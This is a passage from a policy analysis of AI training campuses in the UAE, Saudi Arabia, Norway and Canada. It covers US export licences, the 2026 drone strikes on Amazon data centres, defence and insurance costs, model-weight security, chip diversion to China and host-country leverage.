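
That is over 17 times the 35,000 approved in November 2025. Humain might need fewer licences if customers such as xAI bring their own chips, but those customers would then need licences. The approval is probably enough for the next year or so, because Humain will have few finished buildings to fill. After that, it will need much larger licences or a rule like the UAE's.

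A similar rule for Saudi Arabia seems possible, because the UAE went from a 35,000-chip approval to an open-ended one in eight months. But BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by citing the country's help during the war with Iran and its own export controls, and Saudi Arabia would have to make a similar case. There is no public sign yet that it will soon get the same treatment.

American export rules don't limit the size of a campus in Norway, Canada or France. Microsoft needs no licence for the 30,000 Vera Rubin chips it is renting at Narvik, and Meta needs none for its gigawatt campus in Alberta. MGX's stake in the Fouju campus doesn't trigger a licence requirement either, because BIS applies the ownership test to parent companies in Macau and D:5 countries, and MGX is from the UAE, which is not in D:5. Campuses in these countries would need a licence only in special cases, such as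 renting more than 760 H100s to a Chinese company. Power-rich northern regions can therefore get chips more easily than Saudi Arabia, although they have less electricity to spare.

American rules are one reason that campuses in Inner Mongolia rely on Huawei's chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy slightly by allowing case-by-case review of some chips for China, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. If BIS licensed 100,000 H200s for Horinger, they would more than double the site's computing power, which Epoch AI estimates at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Even then, the site would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's current computing power.

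### Security and reporting conditions

The Commerce Department said in November 2025 that G42 and Humain would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements to receive 35,000 chips each. It didn't publish the requirements, so outsiders don't know how the companies must guard the chips, how often they must report, or whether American officials can inspect the buildings. TNW reports that G42 gave up Huawei and let the US government monitor its data centers, which suggests fairly close supervision.

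The July rule explains more clearly who can receive chips than what recipients must do with them. It mentions an American export control officer stationed in the UAE and requires companies using STA to keep records. It lists no inspections, tracking devices or regular reports for AI chips sent to approved companies. Any such conditions are probably in the agreement between the two governments or in private commitments by the companies.

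Neither government appears to have published the full May 2025 agreement, so it is hard to tell whether the reported limit of 500,000 chips a year still exists. If it does, the UAE could still add roughly 1 to 1.6 GW a year, far more than Khazna is building, so the limit would matter only if several tenants started on the other 4 GW at the same time.

The number of chips that have reached each country is also unclear, because BIS doesn't routinely publish its licences. The monthly reports under the November rule cover only the five countries listed in it, so they won't show how many chips arrive in the Gulf.

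## Missile and drone attack and the move to dispersed sites

Iranian drones knocked out Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, and six months later Amazon said it couldn't recover some of the data stored there. The attacks have led the UAE to reconsider putting 5 GW of AI computing in one place. Reuters' sources expect the first gigawatt to stay near Abu Dhabi with extra protection and the other 4 GW to go to several sites around the country.

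### The strikes on Amazon

On the afternoon of 1 March, the day after the war began, "objects" hit an Amazon data center in the UAE and started a fire, according to the company's status page, quoted by 404 Media. About 60 Amazon services in the region failed. The next day, Amazon said the objects were drones. Two of its sites in the UAE had taken direct hits, and another drone had come down close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it, according to the statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power. Fortune (2026) reported that water from fire suppression caused further damage in some places.

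Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery. Its Bahrain service failed again on about 24 March. Amazon blamed nearby drone activity but didn't confirm any direct damage, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reports that drones struck the Bahrain sites again in April.

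Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one shouldn't affect the others. On 15 September it said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones, or only in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain reached several zones, more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In early March Amazon had mentioned only one damaged site there, so either later attacks caused much of the damage or the first account was incomplete.

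By then the outage had lasted six and a half months. The headline of Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) goes further than Amazon's statement, which was about lost data and resources. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company is replacing the damaged equipment and promised an update "in the coming months". Most customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups or copies.

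Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) also argues that military use made the sites targets. A campus that only trained commercial models could still be attacked, since Iran has already threatened one.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, which described it as not publicly known. Epoch AI had been following the construction in satellite images since 2025, however, so secrecy offered little protection. The campus is roughly 250 km from the Iranian mainland and close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which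 Iran has targeted during the war. There is no public report of a hit on the campus itself.

### Why a training campus is vulnerable

Epoch AI puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $37.9 billion, so each 100 MW building will cost about $3.8 billion with its chips. A long-range Iranian attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. One drone is unlikely to destroy a building that large, but it could stop it from working.

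The cooling units need open air, so they stand on the roof or beside the building, where Epoch AI's researchers, or an attacker, can count them in satellite images. Without cooling, densely packed AI servers overheat within minutes and shut down. The main substation usually stands outdoors too, and its large transformers can take two to four years to replace if the owner has no spares.

Even a small strike could interrupt a training run, because the chips work in lockstep. Developers prepare for ordinary failures by regularly saving the model's weights and the state of the training, then restarting from the last saved copy. If they keep copies on another continent, they won't lose the model as some of Amazon's customers lost their data. They would mainly lose time. Suppose drones disabled one of ten buildings with 60 days of training left. If the run could restart on the other nine, the rest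 would take:

60 days ÷ 0.9 ≈ 67 days

But if the drones hit a substation that served all ten buildings, the run would stop until the power came back. An idle campus costs its owners about $7.8 billion a year in capital, or $650 million a month. The run would also be difficult to move, because hardly anyone has a spare gigawatt of AI chips, whereas Amazon's customers found room in other regions.

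### What Reuters reported in September

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first attacks, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters spoke to six anonymous sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Some details came from only one or two of them.

| Point | Support |
| --- | --- |
| The UAE is revising the 5 GW plan | Six unnamed sources |
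| The campus will probably become a network of sites across the UAE, perhaps with some underground | Four sources |
| The redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment | Three sources |
| The first phase will continue, with some changes to protect it from the air | Two sources |
| The most sensitive data, such as the military's, may go inside mountains | Two sources |
| Blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling are likely | One source |
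| Final plan, cost and schedule | Reuters couldn't determine these |

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it kept the specifics under "continuous review" for security and resilience. This doesn't contradict the sources, since Khazna could be finishing the first buildings as planned while the government redraws the plans for the rest. OpenAI said it was making "good progress" on infrastructure, but neither company confirmed that the plans were being redrawn. The UAE's advanced technology ministry, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco didn't respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

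The news site TNW could not independently confirm the new plan (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*), but Reuters is probably right that a serious review is under way. The campus is not a special case, since Dubai's airport operator has also discussed putting parts of its new airport underground (Warner, 2026, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*). Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure was "vitally necessary". But officials are only considering the plan and could drop it, and a lasting peace with Iran would make one large campus more attractive again.

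If the later phases are built elsewhere, the largest single site in the UAE may never grow beyond 1 GW, less than half of what Microsoft plans at Fairwater Wisconsin. A training run that needed more than 1 GW would then depend on how well the sites could work together.

### What the defences would cost

Reuters didn't report any prices, but rough estimates are possible. Interceptors are expensive to fire. On 4 May alone, the UAE's air defences engaged 12 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and four drones, according to defence ministry figures in Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026). The newest Patriot interceptors cost about $4 million each, and defenders often fire two at each ballistic missile:

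12 × 2 × $4 million ≈ $96 million

That is only about 0.25% of the cost of the first gigawatt. The supply of interceptors is a bigger problem than the money, because the whole country needs them and factories make them slowly.

Interceptors also miss. If all 19 weapons had been heading for one campus and the defences had stopped each with a 95% chance, the chance of at least one getting through would have been:

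1 − 0.95^19 ≈ 62%

The barrage targeted the country rather than the campus, and the 95% figure is an assumption. But the example shows why planners also want buildings that can survive a hit.

Jamming is much cheaper. It can disrupt a drone's satellite navigation or radio link, but it does little against a ballistic missile that steers with its own sensors, and some drones can also navigate without satellites. Strong jamming could also interfere with civilian aircraft near Abu Dhabi.

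Epoch AI allows $12 billion per gigawatt for buildings, land and utility works. If blast-resistant concrete raised that figure by 10 to 25%, it would add $1.2 to 3 billion, or 3 to 8% of the total cost of the campus. Thicker walls would also take longer to build. They would protect the servers from fragments but couldn't enclose the cooling units, which need open air around them. Khazna has already finished the first two buildings, so it would have to add outer walls or screens to those.

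Burying the servers may be easier than it sounds. A 100 MW building needs only about 700 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At 5 square metres per rack, including aisles, they would fit into about half a football pitch. The power and cooling equipment takes up far more room. An underground hall produces as much heat as one on the surface, so pipes would have to carry the heat up to coolers that an attacker could still hit. If the extra pumping raised the PUE by 0.05, a 1 GW site would need another 50 MW. Delay may be the bigger problem, because Khazna would have to give up a design it has just learned to build.

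The mountain sites officials are considering seem better suited to military data than to a training campus. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, far from the new power plants at Al Dhafra.

Backup power is affordable but slow to get. A second gas plant for the first gigawatt would cost about $1.1 billion, but new turbines might not arrive until 2031. Spare transformers and extra cooling units would be quicker to get and would address the most likely kind of damage, so they look like the best value on the list.

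Dispersal makes air defence harder. One set of short-range defences might cover a campus 7 km across, while five separate sites could need five sets. Each site would also need its own substation and security. But a successful attack would disable less of the country's computing.

### Insurers and tenants

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so the owners of a Gulf campus have to buy separate cover or carry the risk themselves. Insurers negotiate such policies privately, and none appears to have published terms for Stargate UAE. A premium of 1.5% a year on the full $37.9 billion would cost:

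$37.9 billion × 0.015 ≈ $570 million a year

The cost of insuring the whole campus against attack would cancel out the saving from a state loan at an interest rate 1.5 percentage points lower. The owners could pay far less by insuring only the largest loss they thought likely, such as the loss of two buildings. Few private insurers would want to cover a whole campus next to an air base that Iran has targeted, so the UAE would probably have to guarantee part of the value itself. A campus in Texas or Alberta has no comparable cost.

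Tenants have been cautious. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't signed a lease in Abu Dhabi by mid-September and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI didn't respond to the newspaper. It may have signed since, but there has been no announcement, even though the first two buildings are finished. If it hasn't signed, it could leave as easily as it left Narvik, and Stargate UAE would have a less certain customer than its sponsors have suggested.

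It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the war, since OpenAI also dropped projects in Norway and Britain, which were not under missile attack. Other customers are still signing up in the region. Nebius reached its preliminary deal for up to 50 MW at Neom in October, seven months after the attacks on Amazon, and Amazon says it remains committed to its customers in Bahrain and the UAE. But those commitments are much smaller than a gigawatt, and a company can more easily accept the risk on a small part of its computing.

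### The war in late 2026

Pauses in the fighting haven't lasted. An interim truce was already breaking down by 28 June, according to RFE/RL's *Iran, US Trade Blame As Attacks Resume Despite Fragile Truce*, and two weeks later the UAE was intercepting missiles and drones again. Iran and the United States again paused their attacks on each other in late July (Gulf News, *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire*, 2026), but Dubai and Sharjah had another missile alert on 18 August. On 31 August, UAE forces dealt with an Iranian drone over the country's territorial waters, according to Ata's *UAE forces deal with drone from Iran over territorial waters* (2026).

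Since then, the reported Iranian attacks have fallen mainly on Bahrain, Kuwait and shipping. *Iran attacks US military radar system in Bahrain with drones* (Abdallah and Choukeir, 2026) reports that the war had reached a stalemate by mid-November, with an American naval blockade of Iran still in place. Vigil Consilium's *Iran–Gulf weekly brief* (2026) reports attacks on tankers off the UAE's east coast, near Dibba and Fujairah, on 4 and 5 December. Attacks on shipping matter to Khazna even if nobody fires at the campus, because chips can arrive by air but transformers and cooling equipment mostly come by sea. Ships are still getting through. The American military says it has protected more than 4,000 commercial vessels passing through the Strait of Hormuz in recent months (Pavithran, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says*).

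Pakistan has offered to host new talks, and Iran's president says his country is open to dialogue. Even if the talks succeed, a tenant signing a lease of five years or more would have to consider whether the peace would last that long.

Saudi Arabia is no safer at the moment. The Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen, have been firing missiles at Riyadh, where Humain is building one of its first campuses. Debris from one missile wounded four people around the start of December. An attack on 9 November started a small fire on the pipeline that carries Saudi oil to the Red Sea, according to Enerdata's *Attacks disrupt oil and gas infrastructure in Saudi Arabia and Iraq* (2026). That attack was in the Medina region, in the west of the country, so building far from the Gulf coast doesn't put a Saudi campus out of range.

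## Security and sovereignty objections to training abroad

A gigawatt campus in the Gulf could probably protect a model from criminals about as well as an American campus could. Neither could reliably stop a determined foreign intelligence service today, and in the Gulf the host government has such a service itself. Critics also worry that Chinese companies could use the chips, that the host would have power over its tenants, and that AI might help undemocratic governments. Gulf governments worry that Washington could cut them off.

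### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The American research organisation RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and military takeover. It grades defences by the kind of attacker they should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of what it takes |
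| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Guarded data centers, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
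| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

A developer that moved a model from Texas to Abu Dhabi would not be giving up a very strong defence. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written about a year later, puts them at roughly SL3. Being in the United States hasn't prevented breaches. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 confidential documents, and in April 2026 outsiders reached an unreleased Anthropic model through a contractor's access.

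Training abroad would add the host government as a potential attacker. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state would try to steal model weights quietly, but it warns that companies will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil. The UAE's intelligence services are capable. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence operatives had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and foreign officials, and three such operatives settled American criminal charges in 2021.

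A host can also interfere during construction. When Soviet workers built a new American embassy in Moscow, they hid listening devices in the structure, and the United States later had to rebuild the top floors with its own workers. More than 5,000 people were working on the Abu Dhabi campus in late 2025.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes draft rules that would make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The rules call for a network with no outside connections, buildings that follow American rules for top-secret rooms, and at least two vetted people present at all times. The paper stresses that owners can't add these features at short notice. Khazna has already finished the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi, and neither it nor its partners have said that the buildings meet any such standard.

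The chips are another weak point, because a host state is well placed to attack them physically. Nvidia's current generation can protect a model from some attacks while it runs, but Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs of this kind aren't meant to stop physical attacks.

A hardware limit on outgoing data would help. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion weights, which take up about 4 terabytes at two bytes each. If only 100 kilobytes could leave the site each second, copying them would take:

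4 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^5 bytes per second = 4 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 15 months

If security rules strictly limited how much data could leave a campus over the network, the owner could still carry out the finished model on encrypted drives. A campus used only for training could tolerate this limit more easily than one that answers millions of users, as Stargate UAE is meant to do. But the limit would make it very hard to link distant campuses for one training run, because they have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. It would therefore favour a single very large site, wherever it is.

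In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. By August 2026, it was more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says developers can already build such sites to SL5 if they accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted access. Training teams change their software constantly, so this helps a training campus only a little.

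An American-run campus in the UAE could plausibly reach SL3 soon, and perhaps SL4 against outside states by the end of the decade. SL5 looks out of reach there, because the site would have to withstand the government that controls the police, the electricity and staff visas. A developer could reduce the risk by training only its less sensitive models in the Gulf, but then it wouldn't be using the campus for its largest runs.

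### Chips and computing for Chinese companies

In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) criticise the July 2026 decision to ease chip exports to the UAE. They point out that export licences had limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers, so those limits ended with the licences. They add that G42 no longer has to meet the security conditions attached to its earlier shipments, and that Washington can now see and control less of what happens in the Gulf.

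Their point about remote use is weaker now than it was in August, because in November the United States restricted the rental of significant amounts of computing to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. It is unclear whether the United States can enforce the rule. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) reports ample evidence that Chinese firms have used shell companies to rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* describes the American enforcement agency as understaffed and underfunded.

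Even a small leak from a gigawatt campus would matter. Epoch AI projects about 2.02 million H100-equivalents for Stargate UAE, so 1% of it would be:

2,020,000 × 0.01 ≈ 20,000 H100-equivalents

That is about a quarter of the computing at Huawei's site in Horinger, one of the largest in Inner Mongolia.

Smuggling the chips themselves looks harder. A source told Reuters in 2025 that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from countries including the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore (*UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). But those routes suit chips that a smuggler can carry. The systems planned for Abu Dhabi are liquid-cooled racks that each hold 72 chips and weigh more than a tonne, and an inspector could count them.

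G42's history explains much of the suspicion. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei and other Chinese companies were important suppliers to Gulf AI firms, including G42, until the American government made G42 get rid of its Chinese hardware. Removing the hardware was a condition of Microsoft's investment in 2024. CEPA adds that G42 had to cut ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers. G42 said that year that it had sold its Chinese investments, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

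The UAE's government also agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to The Straits Times, and the American Security Project reports that Humain has pledged to divest from China. But Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still present in the UAE in 2025. Leber and colleagues point to G42's reported ties to Huawei and say the UAE offered no visible new concessions on China in return for the July decision.

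G42 now has a strong reason to comply with US conditions, because its licence-free access to chips ends in April 2027 unless Washington is satisfied. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which Leber and colleagues agree would improve oversight. But outsiders can't check whether G42 is keeping its promises, because the Commerce Department hasn't published the conditions. Even Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who supports the chip sales, has asked the department to publish them.

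### What a host could do to its tenant

A host government could raise taxes on a campus, cut off its power or seize it. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that undemocratic governments could in principle expropriate large data centers and use the AI inside for their own ends. He said this worried him less than China, which develops advanced AI itself.

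Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues more generally that if much of American AI came to depend on foreign sites, the host countries could use that dependence as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and moving out would be slow and expensive. It compares this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips, though it doubts that AI data centers will ever be as concentrated. It also warns that the United States might have to promise to defend the sites.

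The capacity planned in the UAE is so far too small to give it much leverage over the United States. Stargate UAE would draw about 1.4 GW to supply 1 GW of IT power, less than 5% of the 30 GW that all American AI data centers might need by late 2027. A company that had put its main training run there could still be badly hurt if it lost access. It would keep its progress if it had copied the model elsewhere, but it might wait months for another gigawatt.

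In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon named a related problem the "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company builds a mine, the host country needs the investment and offers good terms. Once the company has spent its money on a mine it can't move, the host can demand more. Oil-producing countries did this to Western companies in the 1970s.

The bargain may be reversed at Stargate UAE. G42 pays for most of the buildings and probably for at least some of the chips, so the Emirati side is the one that can't easily leave. An empty campus could cost its owners about $7.8 billion a year. The chips also lose much of their value within a few years, and replacements have to come from America, so a host that seized the campus would get the current chips but probably couldn't replace them.

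This protection depends on who owns the chips. If Oracle or another American company buys them, or Americans buy most of G42, more of the money at risk will be American. American ownership makes diversion to China less likely, but the UAE would also lose less by putting pressure on the owners.

### Undemocratic governments and offshoring

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is a democracy, and some critics think this alone should rule them out as hosts for the largest campuses. In a July 2025 staff message reported by WIRED, Amodei opposed building large training clusters in the Middle East. He argued that control over part of AI's supply chain could help authoritarian governments gain military dominance or leverage over democracies.

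In the same message, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf. He admitted that this could enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. He thus treats Gulf investment as much less dangerous than Gulf training sites, although he acknowledged that investors can gain some soft power when a company hopes they will invest again. MGX helped lead a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026.

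It makes sense to distinguish between accepting Gulf investment and training models in the Gulf, because a minority investor can't copy the weights or switch off the power. But the two overlap in the UAE, where MGX invests in American AI companies and is also a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus.

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warns that countries could use chips sold for civilian purposes in military programmes or to strengthen authoritarian rule. A government would need far less than a gigawatt for that, because a few megawatts of chips can analyse many camera feeds and messages. The warning is therefore a better argument against selling chips directly to Emirati agencies and companies than against a campus whose chips OpenAI uses.

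The United States could also lose an industry it wants to keep, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in a 2025 essay for Foreign Policy, republished as LCRS Politica's *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*. If one developer uses cheap Gulf energy and capital, they argue, the others will feel pressure to follow, even if Washington allows sales only to American companies. An American official suggested that the most powerful training site in 2029 could be in the UAE, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*.

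That now looks unlikely. Stargate UAE will probably reach 1 GW around the middle of 2029, and Microsoft plans to have more than twice that capacity in Wisconsin a year earlier. At American prices, electricity makes up only about 5 to 8% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt campus, so even free power wouldn't force a competitor to move. Cheap capital could be a stronger attraction than cheap energy.

### Business ties to the president's family

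Leber and colleagues note that key figures around President Trump have benefited from Emirati connections. The largest reported deal involves World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. According to a news report quoted in Law in Action's *How AI Capital Flows to U.A.E*, representatives of an Abu Dhabi royal agreed to buy 49% of the company for half a billion dollars four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, backed the purchase. The buyers were to pay half up front, which would send $187 million to Trump family entities.

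MGX also used the company's stablecoin, a digital token worth one dollar, for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of a stablecoin normally holds a dollar for each token and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn the issuer $80 million a year.

World Liberty has said Trump was not involved in the sale of the 49% stake. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and Trump has said that his family handles the business and that he didn't know about the investment. When the July 2026 rule provided for favourable review of MGX's chip applications, Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked it and called for the commerce secretary to testify, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

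There is no public proof that the payments influenced the export decisions. The Commerce Department gave other reasons for the July rule, including the UAE's help against Iran and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). But the ties give a future administration a reason to reopen the arrangement, which is a risk for anyone financing a campus that won't be finished until after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

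### The case for hosting

Supporters argue that an American company can run a campus abroad with much the same control as it has at home, because it employs the engineers, holds the passwords and remains subject to American law. Washington can also stop the supply of new chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that this lets the United States demand concessions, since nobody else can supply the best chips at scale. War on the Rocks agrees that data centers can give Washington influence, but calls that influence fragile unless the rules are enforceable.

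In a 2025 essay for Foreign Policy, excerpted by the Middle East Institute, Soliman argues that if the United States turns away willing partners, China will quickly fill the gap. For a gigawatt training campus, this isn't convincing yet. Matching the computing projected for Stargate UAE with Huawei's 910C chips would take:

2,020,000 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 2.7 million chips

Huawei had sold only 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026, and China doesn't have enough for itself. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy likewise argued in 2025 that Beijing had no significantly better offer to make.

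The argument works better for smaller systems, such as government clouds and surveillance networks, which Chinese companies can supply. American pressure can also fail. Inkstick's *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE* reports that the Biden administration pressed Abu Dhabi over a suspected Chinese military base at a port. Work on the site ended, but the UAE continued to deepen its ties with Beijing.

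The best reason to build abroad is probably that electricity is scarce in the United States, which the Council on Foreign Relations also cites. Every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is one that American companies don't have to find at home. But for now, the largest American sites are growing faster than the Gulf ones, so the extra capacity is useful but not essential.

### What the hosts fear

Gulf governments could spend tens of billions of dollars on a campus and then lose the chips or models that make it useful. They had a warning in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July, 19 days after the order. A similar order could stop a tenant in Abu Dhabi from offering its best model to local customers, though it wouldn't switch off the chips there.

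American chip policy has also been hard to predict. The rules for the UAE went from a tight national cap to no published limit in 18 months, and a later president could reverse that change just as quickly.

The UAE may have to give up some of its independence to keep its access to chips. It built up G42 as its national AI company, and keeping G42 supplied may now require selling most of the company to Americans. Phenomenal World (2026) observes that earlier Gulf investments in Silicon Valley brought little technology or industry back to the region. A campus at least creates some local expertise, but an American tenant would still own any model it trained there.

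Some Gulf investors are therefore keeping other options open. Leber and colleagues cite MGX's support for the French campus with Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco's partnership with the French quantum computing firm Pasqal.

The same worry exists well beyond the Gulf. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that many countries see models with downloadable weights as the most practical way to avoid depending on one supplier. It suggests that the United States should redefine sovereignty as service that continues in a crisis, rather than control over where the computers are. But the crisis in June came from the US government, so other governments may want more than a promise of continued service.

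### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, where a foreign government's law applies instead of the host's. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to set up the first one in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important state records there, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonia's permission. If an attack destroyed the government's computers in Estonia, it could keep operating using the copies.

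The UAE and Saudi Arabia want to host what CSIS calls "digital embassies". A draft Saudi law of April 2025 would let a foreign state run its own data center in the kingdom under that state's law. It would also let a company operate one under foreign law if the Saudi and foreign governments agreed.

For an American training campus, such a treaty could bar local courts from demanding the model weights and police from searching the servers. It could also rule out new taxes on the site and set compensation for a seizure. These terms would address much of Brookings' concern that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate.

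A data embassy treaty wouldn't stop espionage or guarantee the electricity supply. Diplomatic protection didn't prevent the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. A training campus is also much harder to separate from its host than a room of state records, because it needs a gigawatt of local power and thousands of local workers. The treaty also wouldn't address the hosts' own fear of what Washington might do, because it limits the host's actions but not Washington's.

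### Which objections apply to Norway and Canada

| Concern | UAE and Saudi Arabia | Norway and Canada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft by the host's intelligence service | Serious | Small |
| Theft by other states or by insiders | At least as high as in the United States | Similar to the United States |
| Use by Chinese companies | Moderate | Small |
| Higher charges or interrupted power | Possible, by government decision | Possible, through regulators and ordinary law |
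| Support for undemocratic rule | Yes | No |
| Capacity moving offshore | Yes | Yes |
| Host's dependence on Washington | High | High |

Norway and Canada are both members of NATO, and Canada also belongs to the Five Eyes, the United States' closest intelligence alliance. Courts in both countries can check the security services. An American developer could therefore aim for SL4 or even SL5 in either country with the host government's help, which it couldn't safely rely on in the Gulf.

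Even allied hosts can have leverage over American companies, and Brookings warns that close allies' laws don't always match American interests. Canada offers the clearest examples. Hydro-Québec's planned price rise would eventually apply to existing data centers too, a mild form of the obsolescing bargain. In March 2025, during a trade dispute, Ontario put a 25% surcharge on its electricity exports to three American states. It suspended the charge a day later, but an American company with a gigawatt campus in Canada would have reason to worry about similar measures.

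Canadians also have reasons to worry about American influence. Meta will own the chips in its Alberta campus and decide what runs on them, so the province will supply land and electricity without gaining any AI computing that it controls. Alberta takes on less risk than Abu Dhabi, though, because Meta is paying for the campus.

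## How large a single training run each host could support

By the end of 2030, Abu Dhabi could probably give between 400 MW and 2 GW of IT power to one training run. The range is about 55 MW to 1 GW for Saudi Arabia and 100 to 470 MW for Narvik, the hydro-powered site in northern Norway. The largest American site will probably have at least 3 GW by then. These estimates come from a simple rule:

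power for one run = smallest of three limits × share of the site assigned to the run

The smallest of three limits determines how large a training run a host can support, because spare electricity, for example, can't make up for missing chips. The limits are the electricity supply divided by the PUE, the capacity of the finished buildings, and the number of permitted chips multiplied by the power each one needs.

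Suppose that Humain finishes 200 MW at Al-Saad, its planned 6 GW campus near Riyadh, and can use only the 35,000 chips that Washington approved in November 2025. The limits would be:

- supply: 2,000 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1,430 MW
- buildings: 200 MW
- chips: 35,000 × 3.1 kW ≈ 110 MW

The largest possible run would use 110 MW. If Humain rented half of the chips to other customers, it would use 55 MW.

### Training models or serving users

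The share of a campus's chips used for a single training run is the hardest part to estimate, because the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer users' questions. Epoch AI cautions that a training run doesn't necessarily use a whole data center.

Almost everything the sponsors have said about the Abu Dhabi campus concerns serving users. The partners in Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, promised "low latency inferencing" (quick replies from finished models), according to W.Media's *G42, OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, SoftBank Group and Cisco come together*. In its launch announcement, OpenAI stressed service to people within 2,000 miles and didn't mention training. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the computing was reserved for big American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, but this doesn't stop them from training models there.

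G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said more explicitly in December 2026 that running models was the more important use of data centers and that the world would be short of computing even if companies stopped training new models, Al Bayan reports. He estimated that data centers in the UAE could reach more than half of Europe in under 60 milliseconds. *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (Mercer, 2026) describes Xiao's hope of making AI services an export business, though G42 has named no overseas customers.

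Training at the campus isn't ruled out. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, written when the two governments announced the campus, predicted that it would handle both training and inference. Xiao also mentioned an open model that an Abu Dhabi university is training, but he didn't connect it to the campus.

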